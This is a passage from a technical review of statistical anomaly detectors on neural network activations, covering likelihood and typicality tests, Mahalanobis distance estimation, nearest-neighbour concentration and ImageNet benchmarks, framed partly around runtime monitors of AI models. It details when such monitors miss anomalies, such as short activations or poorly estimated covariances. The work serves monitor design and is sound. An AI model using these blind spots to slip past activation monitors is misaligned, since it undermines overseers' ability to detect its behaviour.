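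Flagging high likelihoods instead of low ones would not solve the problem. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) reports that Glow's likelihood had an AUROC of 0.07 when CIFAR-10 was normal and house numbers were anomalous, but 0.99 when the roles were swapped.

### Testing for typical likelihood

A natural reply is to flag likelihoods that are unusual in either direction. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this into a test for a batch of M inputs. The batch passes if

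| −(1/M) Σ log p(x_m) − H | ≤ ε,

where H is now the entropy, meaning the average of −log p on normal data. They estimate H from the training set. To choose ε, they draw many batches of size M from held-out normal data and set the limit so that about 1% of them fail. For a single input and a Gaussian model, the test accepts only a shell around radius √d.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test caught 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Larger batches help because averaging reduces the ordinary variation in likelihood. But batching requires several inputs from the same source, and a runtime monitor may have to judge one input alone.

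The test also fails when foreign data have ordinary likelihoods. With a model trained on pictures of clothing, it flagged 1% of batches of 25 images of letters, compared with 5% of batches of new clothing images. And it is worse than a one-sided test at catching small outward shifts. For the anomaly with Δ = 5 in 4,096 dimensions, splitting the 1% false-alarm rate between the two sides lowers the share caught from 2.0% to about 1.3%.

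### Changing the coordinates changes the ranking

Both tests depend on density, which in turn depends on the coordinates that describe the data. If z = f(x) is an invertible change of coordinates, then

p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |det J(x)|,

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f, and |det J(x)| is the factor by which f expands volume around x. Stretching a region lowers the density there.

Suppose x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere. In the coordinate z = x², the density is 5 at x = 0.1 and 0.56 at x = 0.9. In the coordinate z = 1 − (1 − x)², the two values swap. Both coordinates contain the same information as x, but judging by density, x = 0.9 looks more anomalous in the first and x = 0.1 looks more anomalous in the second.

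Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that such changes can produce almost any ranking. Let s(x) be any continuous score that stays above some positive number. If the data have positive density throughout a convex region, there are coordinates in which the density at every point equals s(x). The construction changes only the last coordinate:

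z_d = ∫₀^{x_d} p(x₁, …, x_{d−1}, t) / s(x₁, …, x_{d−1}, t) dt.

This change of coordinates expands volume by a factor of p/s, so the new density is p ÷ (p/s) = s. A model that computes the density exactly could therefore assign higher density to anomalies than to normal points. Testing for typicality doesn't avoid the problem, because in some coordinates the density is constant and every point is typical.

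Fixing the target distribution of a normalizing flow, usually to a standard Gaussian, does not remove this freedom. Le Lan and Dinh show that in two or more dimensions, an invertible map can exchange any two points, and so their densities, while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The proof first maps the data to a uniform distribution on a cube. It then twists a region around the midpoint of the two points, rotating the two points by 180 degrees and points further out by less and less. The twist preserves volume, so the distribution stays uniform, and reversing the first map restores the original distribution with the two points exchanged.

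A linear change of coordinates scales volume by the same factor everywhere, so it can't change how inputs rank by density. It doesn't change their Mahalanobis distances either. The nonlinear steps between a network's layers can change the density ranking, so perfect density models at two layers could rank the same inputs differently by how anomalous they are.

These worst-case results don't show that trained networks rearrange densities this badly. Some researchers instead blame the detection failures on estimation error. If images of house numbers are impossible under the true distribution of CIFAR-10, a perfect model would give them zero density and flag them all. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight Gaussian noise in the images makes the densities of both datasets positive everywhere.

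One way to avoid this problem is to score inputs by a ratio of two densities, p(x)/p_background(x). The expansion factor appears in both densities and cancels, but the builder has to choose the background distribution, which means guessing where anomalies lie. Ren and colleagues' difference of two Mahalanobis distances is a ratio of this kind on a log scale. A probe also estimates such a ratio, but it uses labelled anomalies instead of a guessed background distribution.

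### Why the failure is rare in tabular data

Tabular data seldom shows the reversal found in images. Kim and colleagues tested a normalizing flow against 13 other detectors on 47 tabular datasets. The flow had the highest average AUROC, 0.858, and scored below 0.5 on only one dataset, where eight of the other detectors also did. However, they chose each method's settings to maximise its average AUROC on these same datasets, which someone building a detector without labelled anomalies couldn't do.

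They attribute the difference from images to lower dimension and weaker correlations between features. For a perfect model of the normal distribution P, and anomalies from a distribution Q, the average log likelihood of normal data exceeds that of anomalies by

KL(Q‖P) + H(Q) − H(P).

KL(Q‖P) measures how badly P describes data from Q and is never negative. Anomalies get a higher average log-likelihood than normal data if the entropy of normal data exceeds that of anomalies by more than KL(Q‖P). When the features are independent, the entropies and the KL divergence add up across dimensions, so a small advantage for anomalies in each dimension becomes a large one in total.

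For the Gaussian anomalies with standard deviation 0.9, the expression equals −0.095d. In 10 dimensions this is about −1, while the log likelihood of normal data has a standard deviation of 2.2. In 4,096 dimensions the expression equals −389, while the standard deviation of the log likelihood is only 45. Most of the 47 tables have fewer than 100 features.

As a check, Kim and colleagues reduced images to fewer components. When CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs, was the normal data and house numbers were the anomalies, the AUROC rose from 0.08 with 1,024 components to 0.35 with 30. Reducing the dimension therefore weakened the reversal but didn't remove it, since 0.35 is still worse than chance.

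Their tests on embeddings, which are activations from pretrained networks, are more relevant to activation detectors. The flow beat the other deep detectors on nine of ten image and text datasets, and none showed a clear reversal. But its AUROC was only 0.50 on film reviews, 0.62 on Amazon reviews and 0.58 on house numbers, against 0.95 on CIFAR-10. A likelihood that ranks inputs correctly on average can still be nearly useless as a monitor.

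Kim and colleagues also use a theorem by Guédon and Milman on vector lengths. It covers isotropic distributions, whose coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated, provided that the logarithm of the density is concave. Gaussian and uniform distributions are examples. For constants C and c and any t > 0,

P( | ‖X‖ − √d | ≥ t√d ) ≤ C e^(−c√d·min(t³, t)).

If a flow maps both normal data and anomalies to distributions of this kind, the ratio of their vectors' lengths to √d approaches 1 as d grows. Length alone would then give a detector little basis for telling them apart.

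The theorem is sound, but applying it to anomalies assumes much of the conclusion. An isotropic distribution has an average squared length of exactly d by definition, so assuming that anomalies are isotropic already rules out the shifts and changes in variance that a detector could detect. Convergence relative to √d also allows differences that are large compared with the spread of 0.7 in D. In simulations with two shifted Gaussians, the flow's AUROC fell towards 0.5 as d grew, but not after the researchers swapped the two distributions or changed the flow's activation function. They did not see the effect in real data.

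### When every point is about equally far away

Nearest-neighbour scores don't need a density model, but they need some points to be meaningfully closer than others. In *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?*, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) proved that the distance to the nearest point approaches the distance to the farthest one as dimension grows, under broad conditions that don't require the coordinates to be independent or identically distributed. They saw the effect in experiments with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions.

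A near neighbour is a weak sign of normality when the standard deviation of the distances between points is negligible compared with their mean, as it is in a single high-dimensional Gaussian cloud. Two random activations in 4,096 dimensions are nearly at right angles as seen from the mean, and each is about 64 from it, so by Pythagoras they are about √(64² + 64²) ≈ 90.5 apart. With 50,000 reference points, the nearest neighbour of a typical activation is about 87 away and the farthest point about 94. In two dimensions, the farthest point would be hundreds of times as far away as the nearest.

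Real data can avoid this concentration of distances if they form well-separated clusters, since points in the same cluster are then much closer together than points in different clusters. Distances can still concentrate within each cluster. Strong correlations between dimensions also reduce concentration, because the data then vary substantially in fewer directions.

An anomaly with Δ = 5 adds 25 to its average squared distance from the reference points. This raises its typical distance from 90.5 to about 90.6, while the neighbour distances of normal points vary by about 0.5, depending on how far each point is from the mean. In this setting the nearest-neighbour score is essentially another measure of distance from the mean, and it is no better at detecting the shift. It also fails in the same way at the centre, where a point is only about 64 from the reference points and so looks less isolated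 than any normal activation.

### Hubs and antihubs

Points that lie slightly closer to the centre are slightly closer to everything else. When all distances are nearly equal, this small difference puts them in the neighbour lists of very many points. These points are called hubs, while points that appear in almost no lists are called antihubs.

Let N_k(x) be the number of points that have x among their k nearest neighbours. Angiulli (2019), in *CFOF*, uses a formula for its expected value in high dimensions. For Gaussian data it becomes

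N_k(x) ≈ n Φ( (√6 Φ⁻¹(k/n) − √2 z) / 2 ),

where n is the number of points, Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable, and z is the squared distance of x from the mean, expressed in standard deviations above or below its average. With n = 10,000 and k = 50, a point appears in 50 lists on average. But a point with z = −2 appears in about 410, and one with z = 0 in only 8.

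Some detectors treat a low N_k as a sign of an anomaly. According to the formula, about a fifth of these normal points would appear in fewer than one list on average, so such a detector has trouble telling anomalies from ordinary antihubs. Hubs also affect the usual nearest-neighbour score, because the same few central reference points can make a wide variety of inputs look normal, including anomalous ones.

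### A score that does not concentrate

Angiulli shows that several common scores also concentrate. For the local outlier factor, which Johnston and colleagues tried on language models, every point's score approaches 1. Isolation forest, which counts how many random cuts of the space it takes to isolate a point, also loses contrast. In 10,000 dimensions, its score was almost unrelated to a point's distance from the mean.

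His alternative, the Concentration Free Outlier Factor (CFOF), asks how long neighbour lists have to be before a point appears in enough of them:

CFOF(x) = the smallest k/n for which N_k(x) ≥ ϱn,

where ϱ is a fraction that the user chooses. With 10,000 points and ϱ = 0.005, the lists have to grow until x appears in 50 of them. For high-dimensional data with independent, identically distributed coordinates, Angiulli derives

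CFOF(x) ≈ Φ( (z√(κ − 1) + 2Φ⁻¹(ϱ)) / √(κ + 3) ).

Here κ is the kurtosis of the coordinates, which measures how heavy their tails are and equals 3 for a Gaussian. The formula doesn't depend on the dimension d, so the scores keep their spread however large d becomes, provided that κ is greater than 1. The table applies both formulas to Gaussian data with n = 10,000.

| Squared distance from the mean | Lists of length 50 that contain the point | List length needed to appear in 50 lists |
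|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations below average | 410 | 6 |
| Average | 8 | 177 |
| 2 standard deviations above average | 0.02 | 1,714 |

CFOF spreads the scores out without improving their ranking. The formula increases with z, and Angiulli proves that in high dimensions the CFOF outliers are the points farthest from the mean. True-positive rates, false-positive rates and AUROC depend only on the ranking, so in a single Gaussian cloud CFOF would detect the shift of Δ = 5 no better than distance from the mean does.

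CFOF has a practical advantage when data form several clusters. Moving or rescaling a cluster doesn't change its CFOF scores, so a tight cluster and a loose one with the same shape and number of points contribute the same number of outliers. Distance from the overall mean would mostly flag points in the clusters far from that mean.

### Compressing the space

Another response is to train a representation in which normal data spread out less. Ascarate and colleagues do this with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and reconstructs the images from them. In an ordinary variational autoencoder, the codes resemble samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian, so they lie near the surface of a sphere. Whichever direction we call "north", nearly all the codes lie close to the equator, because most of the sphere's area is there.

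The researchers describe each d-dimensional code by a radius and d − 1 angles. During training, they push the angles of normal images towards zero, which gathers the codes into a small region near one pole. This reduces the area the codes occupy much faster than shrinking the sphere would. In 20 dimensions, reducing already small angles by 5% leaves about 0.006% of the area, whereas reducing the radius by 5% leaves 38%. An image's anomaly score is the average distance from its code to the three nearest training codes.

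This raised the AUROC from 0.664 for an ordinary variational autoencoder to 0.764 on Mars rover images, and from 0.741 to 0.789 on galaxy images. At a threshold that flags 5% of normal images, the share of anomalies missed fell from 66% to 62% on the Mars images but rose from 77% to 80% on the galaxy images. The training compresses only normal images into a small region and doesn't force anomalies to stay outside it. Using the method on an existing language model would also require training a separate encoder on the model's activations or retraining the model.

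## False alarms from fitting the normal distribution on too few samples

Nobody knows the true mean and covariance of a network's normal activations. The builder of a Mahalanobis detector estimates them from a reference set of n activations x₁, …, x_n, using the sample mean x̄ and the sample covariance

S = [(x₁ − x̄)(x₁ − x̄)ᵀ + … + (x_n − x̄)(x_n − x̄)ᵀ] / (n − 1).

With d = 4,096, the covariance matrix S has about 8.4 million distinct entries. A reference set of 8,192 activations contains 33.6 million numbers, or four for each entry. With so little data, new normal inputs have about twice the squared distance of the reference inputs, so a threshold based on the reference inputs flags almost all of the new ones.

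### Why new inputs look farther away

The average squared distance of the reference points follows from algebra alone, whatever their distribution. Adding up (x_i − x̄)ᵀS⁻¹(x_i − x̄) over all n points gives the trace of S⁻¹ times (n − 1)S, which is (n − 1)d. The average is therefore

d(n − 1)/n.

For a new point from the same Gaussian distribution, the expected squared distance is

d(1 + 1/n)(n − 1)/(n − d − 2).

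The factor 1 + 1/n comes from the error in the mean and hardly matters. The last factor comes from inverting S. On average, S⁻¹ is (n − 1)/(n − d − 2) times the true Σ⁻¹, a ratio that grows without limit as n falls towards d + 2.

The two averages differ because S is estimated from the reference points. A reference point that lies far out in some direction raises the estimated variance in that direction, which lowers its own distance. A new point has no effect on S, and it varies with the true variance in every direction, including those where S underestimates it. The inverse of S gives those directions too much weight.

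With n = 8,192 samples and d = 4,096 dimensions, the squared Mahalanobis distance averages 4,096 for reference points and 8,196 for new points. *Assessing and Visualizing Matrix Variate Normality* (2019) shows that the reference distances follow exactly a rescaled beta distribution, with a standard deviation of 64 in this case. The new distances follow a rescaled F distribution with a standard deviation of 256, which can be derived from a result in *Modified confidence intervals for the Mahalanobis distance* (Garthwaite, Elfadaly and Crawford, 2017). A threshold that flags 1% of the reference points is about 4,244, which is more than 15 of the new points' standard deviations below their average.

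The table shows how slowly the problem shrinks as the reference set grows. The last column assumes the builder has reset the threshold on new data.

| Reference points (d = 4,096) | Average D², reference points | Average D², new normal points | New normal points flagged at the "1%" threshold | Δ needed to catch 90% after resetting the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,608 | 4,095 | 37,009 | practically all | 33 |
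| 8,192 | 4,096 | 8,196 | practically all | 22 |
| 40,960 | 4,096 | 4,551 | 99% | 19 |
| 409,600 | 4,096 | 4,137 | 3% | 18 |

Even with a hundred reference points per dimension, the false-positive rate is about three times what the builder intended. Collecting that many points is also harder than it seems. A detector that averages activations over an answer gets only one point per transcript. A detector that scores single tokens gets many more, but tokens from the same text resemble each other, so 1,000 of them give less information about Σ than 1,000 independent samples. The formulas also assume Gaussian data, and the lengths of real activations can vary far more than the lengths of Gaussian samples.

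If n is no larger than d, S has no inverse, because the reference points span at most n − 1 directions and S assigns zero variance to the rest. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) points this out for the closely related test of whether two groups have the same mean. A common workaround is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts S only in the directions where the reference points vary. With 1,000 reference points in 4,096 dimensions, this leaves out 3,097 directions, provided the points span n − 1 directions. Under the same condition, every reference point has the same squared distance, (n − 1)²/n, or about 998, so the reference set can't be used to choose a threshold.

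### What a held-out calibration set repairs

The simplest fix for the false alarms is to set the threshold using normal inputs that weren't used to estimate x̄ and S. Their distances are inflated in the same way as those of future normal inputs, so a threshold that flags 1% of them will flag about 1% of future normal inputs, as long as both come from the same source. In the example, the threshold rises from about 4,244 to about 8,800.

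Benchmark results can easily fail to show that this step is needed, because AUROC compares the scores of new normal inputs with those of new anomalous ones, and both are inflated. A detector can therefore have a good AUROC and still flag every new normal input at the threshold its builder chose.

Recalibration doesn't restore the power that the detector lost because of errors in S. An anomaly with Δ = 5 now raises D² by about 50 instead of 25, but the standard deviation of D² on normal inputs has grown from 90.5 to 256. The ratio of the two therefore falls from 0.28 to 0.20, and the share of anomalies caught at 1% false positives falls from 2.0% to about 1.7%. This drop is small only because the detector was already close to chance. The loss is clearer for larger shifts, since catching 90% of anomalies now requires a Δ of about 22 instead of 18.

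The ratio shrinks by the factor √(1 − d/n), which is 0.71 here. Bai and Saranadasa (1996), in *Effect of High Dimension*, found the same factor in the power of Hotelling's T² test, which checks whether two groups have the same mean by computing a Mahalanobis distance between their sample means. They attribute the loss to the inaccuracy of the estimated covariance. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, the variances that S assigns to its own principal directions (its eigenvalues) spread over the range from

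(1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))².

With n = 8,192 samples and d = 4,096 dimensions, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance range from 0.09 to 2.9. Its inverse then gives some directions 34 times as much weight as others, although all directions should be weighted equally. Even with a hundred samples per dimension, the largest eigenvalue is about 1.5 times the smallest.

Holding out data for calibration also leaves less for fitting. If the builder holds out 2,000 of the 8,192 activations, the factor drops from 0.71 to 0.58.

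An experiment with an inspection robot shows how hard it can be to judge a detector of this kind from its reported error rates. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) used videos that a gauge-inspecting robot recorded in an office and at an industrial site. They trained one video-prediction model on successful readings and another on known failures, and set thresholds using 45 successful and 37 failed videos. A Mahalanobis distance on the models' internal representations flagged all 53 videos with glare, shadows or blur. But the researchers describe it as "prone to overfitting to the calibration set" and warn that it can misclassify valid successes that merely look different.

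The paper's main results list the Mahalanobis detector as correctly classifying 90%, 95% and 100% of successes and failures, with thresholds at the 90%, 95% and 100% quantiles. The first two figures can't be shares of the 45 successful test videos, because 90% of 45 is 40.5 and 95% is 42.75. They match the chosen quantiles exactly, as one would expect on the data used to set the thresholds, so they are weak evidence about false alarms on new videos. A simpler score, the error in predicting the next frame's representation, doesn't require inverting a covariance matrix. With the threshold at the 90% quantile, it correctly classified about 91% of each of the three groups.

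### Contaminated reference sets

Collecting more reference data can introduce anomalies into the reference set. *The Distribution of Robust Distances* (Hardin and Rocke, 1999) describes how a cluster of outliers can pull the estimated mean and covariance towards itself, making its own members look normal ("masking") or ordinary points look distant ("swamping"). In the paper's example of 75 points in three dimensions, 14 are outliers by construction, but the ordinary Mahalanobis distance reveals only one of them.

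Many estimators designed to resist outliers can fail if outliers make up more than 1/(d + 1) of the data, where d is the number of dimensions. With d = 4,096, two outliers among 8,192 inputs exceed that share.

The minimum covariance determinant can tolerate many more outliers. It estimates the mean and covariance from only the most compact subset of a fixed size, which is always more than half of the points. The most compact subset is the one whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. For 8,192 points in 4,096 dimensions, Hardin and Rocke's rule gives a subset of 6,144, or three quarters of the points. Using fewer points makes the estimate less accurate, and the points left out have inflated distances, much like new points. The best subset is also hard to find. Trying every half of just 100 points would require computing about 10²⁹ determinants, so programs start from random subsets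 and improve them step by step.

### Shrinkage

The most common way to stabilise the inverse is to mix S with a simpler matrix:

S_shrunk = (1 − α)S + α · (average variance) · I,

where I is the identity matrix and α is between 0 and 1. This pulls all the eigenvalues towards their average, so none of them is close to zero and S_shrunk always has an inverse. The Ledoit–Wolf method estimates the α that minimises the expected squared error of the covariance matrix. A more accurate covariance matrix doesn't necessarily give a more accurate distance, though, and *Optimal Recovery of Precision Matrix for Mahalanobis Distance* (2019) derives a different way of adjusting the eigenvalues, aimed at the distance itself.

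Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured how much the covariance estimate matters on a language model. They trained RoBERTa, a small model with d = 768, to recognise the purpose of a user's request from five examples per category, then tried to detect requests outside all the categories. The AUROC was 0.85 with a covariance estimated from 60 activations and 0.99 with one estimated from 30,000. Both estimates used the same model, so its activations already separated the two kinds of request well, and the lower score came from the poor covariance estimate. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 activations, well below 768, so the variation that mattered probably lay in far fewer than 768 directions.

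In a larger comparison on the same dataset, shrinkage with α = 0.1 raised the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94 without any extra data. When set to catch 95% of the foreign requests, the detector flagged 36% of normal requests without shrinkage and 19% with it. A false alarm rate of 19% is still far too high for most monitors. On a dataset with 150 categories and ten examples of each, the detector did equally well with and without shrinkage.

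Shrinkage makes the detector less sensitive to directions with very little variance. Suppose activations have 10 directions with a standard deviation of 10, 4,085 with 0.1, and one with 0.01. An anomaly that moves the activation by 0.25 in the direction with the least variance has Δ = 25, and a detector using the true covariance almost never misses it. Shrinkage with α = 0.1 adds 0.025 to every variance, which is 250 times the true variance in that direction. The anomaly then adds 2.5 to D² instead of 625. Since D² has a standard deviation of about 27 on non-anomalous activations, the detector does barely better than chance.

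### Shared and diagonal covariances

When the data has labelled classes, a detector's builder can also need fewer samples by estimating fewer parameters. Lee and colleagues, for example, use a single covariance matrix for all classes. With a thousand classes, separate matrices would have a thousand times as many entries to estimate.

*A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Chen and Linderman, 2025) tested whether the 1,000 classes of ImageNet share a covariance matrix. The classes' covariance matrices differed more than sampling error alone could explain, so the researchers gave each class its own matrix, with a prior that pulls it towards the shared one. The pull is stronger when the classes appear to differ less.

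On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class for activations with d = 512, this full-covariance model beat the shared covariance. Its AUROC was 0.906 against 0.898 on foreign images similar to the training data, and 0.935 against 0.924 on less similar ones. On ImageNet, which has at most 1,300 training images per class for d = 768, it did much worse than the shared covariance, with an AUROC of 0.707 against 0.793 on similar images and 0.863 against 0.927 on less similar ones.

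Linderman and colleagues then compressed the ImageNet activations to fewer dimensions and found that the full model stopped improving beyond about 128 dimensions. They suspect overfitting, which fits the difference between the two datasets. They also suggest that their prior may be a poor one in high dimensions, because a single number controls how strongly all the entries of a large covariance matrix move towards the shared one. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

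A diagonal covariance estimates only the variance of each coordinate, so it needs 4,096 numbers instead of 8.4 million. *MMDCP* (2025), a method that detects outliers and classifies data together, uses this approach when the dimension is large relative to the sample size. In the ImageNet experiment, a diagonal model reached 0.806 on similar images, slightly better than the shared covariance, but only 0.909 on less similar ones.

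A diagonal covariance misses any anomaly that shows only in how coordinates vary together. Suppose two coordinates each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, so they nearly always rise and fall together. A point at (1, −1) breaks this pattern. The full covariance gives it a squared distance of 200, but the diagonal one gives it 2, which is the average for a normal point. In *A More Powerful Two-Sample Test in High Dimensions using Random Projection*, Lopes, Jacob and Wainwright (2011) likewise found that tests based on diagonal estimates lose power when variables are correlated.

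### Projection onto fewer directions

Keeping only the k directions with the most variance also reduces the estimation error, because the accuracy then depends mainly on k/n instead of d/n. If the directions were fixed in advance, with k = 120 and n = 8,192, the squared Mahalanobis distance of new normal points would average about 122 instead of the ideal 120. *ReMaD* (2026) argues for dropping the other directions on the grounds that a network may leave many of its features unused in a given application, and that Mahalanobis distance then magnifies their noise.

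How much the detector loses by ignoring the other directions depends on the network and the anomaly. Ren and colleagues found the useful signal in the 120 directions with the most variance. But *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on image classifiers suggesting that foreign inputs typically stand out more in the directions with the least variance. Its method keeps all the directions and, for each new input, reduces the estimated variance along that input's low-variance component, which makes the distance more sensitive there.

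Ho and colleagues tried shrinkage and projection on their robot. Each made the inverse more stable but also blurred the difference between normal and anomalous videos.

Lopes and colleagues instead project onto k random directions and invert the covariance in that smaller space. This works even if n is smaller than d, and it preserves some information about correlations. They recommend k = n/2. However, the projection discards part of the anomaly. If all directions have equal variance, it keeps k/d of Δ² on average. With 1,000 reference points and d = 4,096, k is 500, and an anomaly's Δ² falls from 25 to about 3. The method does better when a few directions hold most of the variance.

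### What a batch can reveal

A monitor that can wait for many inputs has an advantage over one that scores each input alone, because several anomalies may share a direction. Suppose a batch holds n activations, rescaled so that normal ones have variance 1 in every direction. A share π of them are anomalies, all shifted by Δ along the same unknown direction. The variance along that direction is then

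1 + π(1 − π)Δ².

With 5% anomalies and Δ = 5, the added variance is 0.05 × 0.95 × 25 ≈ 1.19.

The natural way to look for this direction is to compute the leading eigenvector of the batch's sample covariance, which is the direction in which the batch varies most. Every batch has such a direction, even one with no anomalies. The Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition, a result from random matrix theory, implies that in large samples the leading eigenvector carries information about the shared direction only if the added variance exceeds √(d/n), and that below this threshold it is essentially a random direction.

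For n = 40,960 and d = 4,096, the threshold is √0.1 ≈ 0.32, well below 1.19. Sampling noise alone produces eigenvalues up to about 1.73, while the anomalies produce one at about 2.37. Its eigenvector is about 22 degrees away from the true direction. This eigenvector can be used as a probe on new inputs, with a threshold on both sides because its sign is arbitrary. The probe would catch about 98% of such anomalies at a 1% false-positive rate. The distance detector catches 2% of them even with the true mean and covariance.

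The batch mean also moves, by πΔ = 0.25. This shift is tiny for a single activation, but averaging 40,960 activations removes most of the noise. If the normal mean and covariance are known, the squared Mahalanobis distance of the batch mean, multiplied by n, rises by 2,560, or 28 times its ordinary standard deviation. Bai and Saranadasa studied this kind of comparison. It gives strong evidence that the batch has changed, but its estimate of the direction is less accurate, about 52 degrees off.

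Rarer anomalies need much larger batches. With Δ = 5, the leading eigenvector begins to reveal the direction at about 2,900 inputs if 5% are anomalous, but only at about 67,000 if 1% are. Errors in the reference covariance also raise the threshold that the added variance must exceed. If the builder rescales the batch with a covariance estimated from 40,960 reference activations, the threshold rises from about 0.32 to about 0.60, which the 5% example still exceeds.

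The method fails if each anomaly shifts in a different direction, because no single direction then gains much variance. It also responds to harmless changes, such as when a group of users starts asking about a new topic, so someone has to inspect the inputs that lie furthest along the direction it finds. An agent may also have acted on thousands of inputs before the batch is large enough to analyse.

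## Benchmarks on image classifiers: when distance detectors work and fail

Distance detectors usually have enough reference data for image classifiers trained on ImageNet, which contains about 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. SwinV2-B, a strong ImageNet classifier, has d = 1,024 in the layer that detectors usually use, which gives about 1,250 reference images per dimension. Yet distance detectors work well on some of these networks and badly on others. Much of the difference comes from activations that don't follow the Gaussian model.

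### The detectors and the images they have to catch

Lee and colleagues began this line of work in 2018 with the class-wise Mahalanobis distance, which they computed at several layers. Later researchers mostly used only the last layer before the classifier's output. In 2021, Ren and colleagues introduced the relative Mahalanobis distance, which is the difference between two distances. Sun and colleagues introduced a nearest-neighbour detector in 2022.

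A recent variant, *MahaVar* (2026), uses the distances to all the class means instead of only the nearest one. A normal image is close to one class mean and much farther from the others, while a foreign image has more even distances, so the variance of the distances helps to tell them apart. On ImageNet and CIFAR-100, this gave the best results of the methods in the paper's comparison.

Benchmarks divide out-of-distribution images into near and far. Near images show things that resemble the training classes but don't belong to them, such as an animal species that ImageNet lacks. Far images, such as close-ups of textures, resemble the training data less. Müller and Hein compared detectors on 44 ImageNet classifiers, using two sets of near images and three of far ones. The table shows the average share of out-of-distribution images missed when the threshold flags 5% of normal images.

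| Detector | Near images missed | Far images missed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's own confidence | 65.6% | 44.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 69.5% | 35.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 62.5% | 29.1% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 58.8% | 30.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance, activations scaled to length one | 52.9% | 23.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance, activations scaled to length one | 53.3% | 29.3% |

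Every detector misses more than half of the near images on average. Nearest-neighbour distance does worse on them than the classifier's own confidence, which requires no model of the activations. The relative distance, which Ren and colleagues designed for near images, does better than the ordinary distance on those images but slightly worse on far ones.

### A better classifier with a worse detector

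Results vary widely between the networks in these averages. On NINCO, a collection of near images that its makers checked for stray ImageNet objects, the Mahalanobis detector missed 58.2% of the images with SwinV2-B and 31.3% with an older design, a Vision Transformer trained with a recipe called augreg. SwinV2-B is nevertheless the more accurate classifier, at 87.1% against 84.5%.

To find out why, Müller and Hein checked whether the activations of each class really form a Gaussian cloud. If they did, the lengths of the activation vectors would concentrate. For a Gaussian with mean μ and variances λ₁, …, λ_d along its principal directions, the squared length has

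mean = Σ λ_i + ‖μ‖² and variance = Σ (2λ_i² + 4μ_i²λ_i),

where μ_i is the component of the mean along direction i. In high dimensions the standard deviation is usually small compared with the mean, so all activations of a class should have nearly the same length.

Artificial activations drawn from the Gaussians that the detector had fitted to SwinV2-B had tightly clustered lengths. The lengths of real activations varied much more, both between and within classes, and had heavy tails, meaning extreme values were far more common than under a Gaussian. For the augreg network, activation lengths roughly matched the Gaussian model's predictions.

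SwinV2-B also violates the assumption that all classes share one covariance. Müller and Hein measured the squared relative difference between each class's variance and the shared variance, averaged over directions and classes. The average was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.05 for the augreg network, so the variance of a typical class differs from the shared variance by about 50% in SwinV2-B and 22% in the augreg network (the square roots of those averages).

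These departures affect which images the detector flags. In SwinV2-B, longer activations tend to have larger Mahalanobis distances, whether the image is normal or foreign. Many foreign images have fairly short activations, so the detector misses them. False alarms are also spread unevenly across classes. The 5% of normal test images that the detector flagged came from only 634 of the 1,000 classes, whereas a random 5% would come from a little over 900.

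Müller and Hein then multiplied the activations of the NINCO images by a constant to change their lengths, and left those of the normal images alone. The detector caught every NINCO image at twice the original length and missed every one at half the length or less, all the way down to zero. It therefore accepts the zero vector, which carries no information about any class, much as a density detector accepts the empty middle of a Gaussian cloud.

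This probably explains an odd failure in earlier benchmarks, where Mahalanobis detectors missed images of random noise or a single colour. Such images contain little variation, so they often produce small activations. The detector on SwinV2-B failed on ten of 17 such artificial image types, missing at least 10% of the images in each.

Variation in length can make anomalies much harder to detect. Suppose each normal activation's displacement from its class mean is a Gaussian vector multiplied by a random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. With d = 1,024, D² then has a standard deviation of about 210 instead of 45, and the shift Δ has to be about 28 instead of 13 to catch 90% of anomalies at a 1% false-positive rate. The added variation in D² grows in proportion to d, while the Gaussian noise grows only as √d, so the same 10% variation in length hurts detection more in a wider network.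 The Gaussian calculations already make narrow shifts look hard to detect, but they can still underestimate the difficulty with real activations.

### Scaling activations to length one

Müller and Hein propose a simple correction, which they call Mahalanobis++. It divides each activation by its length,

x̂ = x / ‖x‖,

and then fits the class means and the shared covariance to the scaled vectors. New inputs get the same treatment. This discards the length and keeps only the direction of the vector.

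Scaling reduced the share of NINCO images missed on SwinV2-B from 58.2% to 31.3%, the same as the augreg network's original figure. The squared departure from the shared covariance fell from 0.26 to 0.12, the false alarms spread over 728 classes instead of 634, and the detector no longer failed on any of the 17 artificial image types. Across all 44 networks and five collections, the average share missed fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. ConvNeXtV2-L, a large network, had the best NINCO result, missing 18.4% of the images with scaling and 34.6% without it.

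On a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive method, which pulls images of the same class together, the detector using unscaled distance had an AUROC of 0.482 on NINCO, slightly worse than chance. Scaling raised the AUROC to 0.881. Scaling adds no information to the activations, so they already contained the evidence needed to recognise most of these images.

Scaling the activations does not fix every network. ConvNeXt-B, trained on ImageNet alone, failed on 16 of the 17 artificial image types before scaling and on 15 afterwards. Three of the 44 networks did worse on average with scaled activations, including two augreg networks, whose activation lengths already behaved well. In the augreg network used for comparison above, scaling raised the share of NINCO images missed from 31.3% to 35.7%, so the lengths had evidently carried some useful signal.

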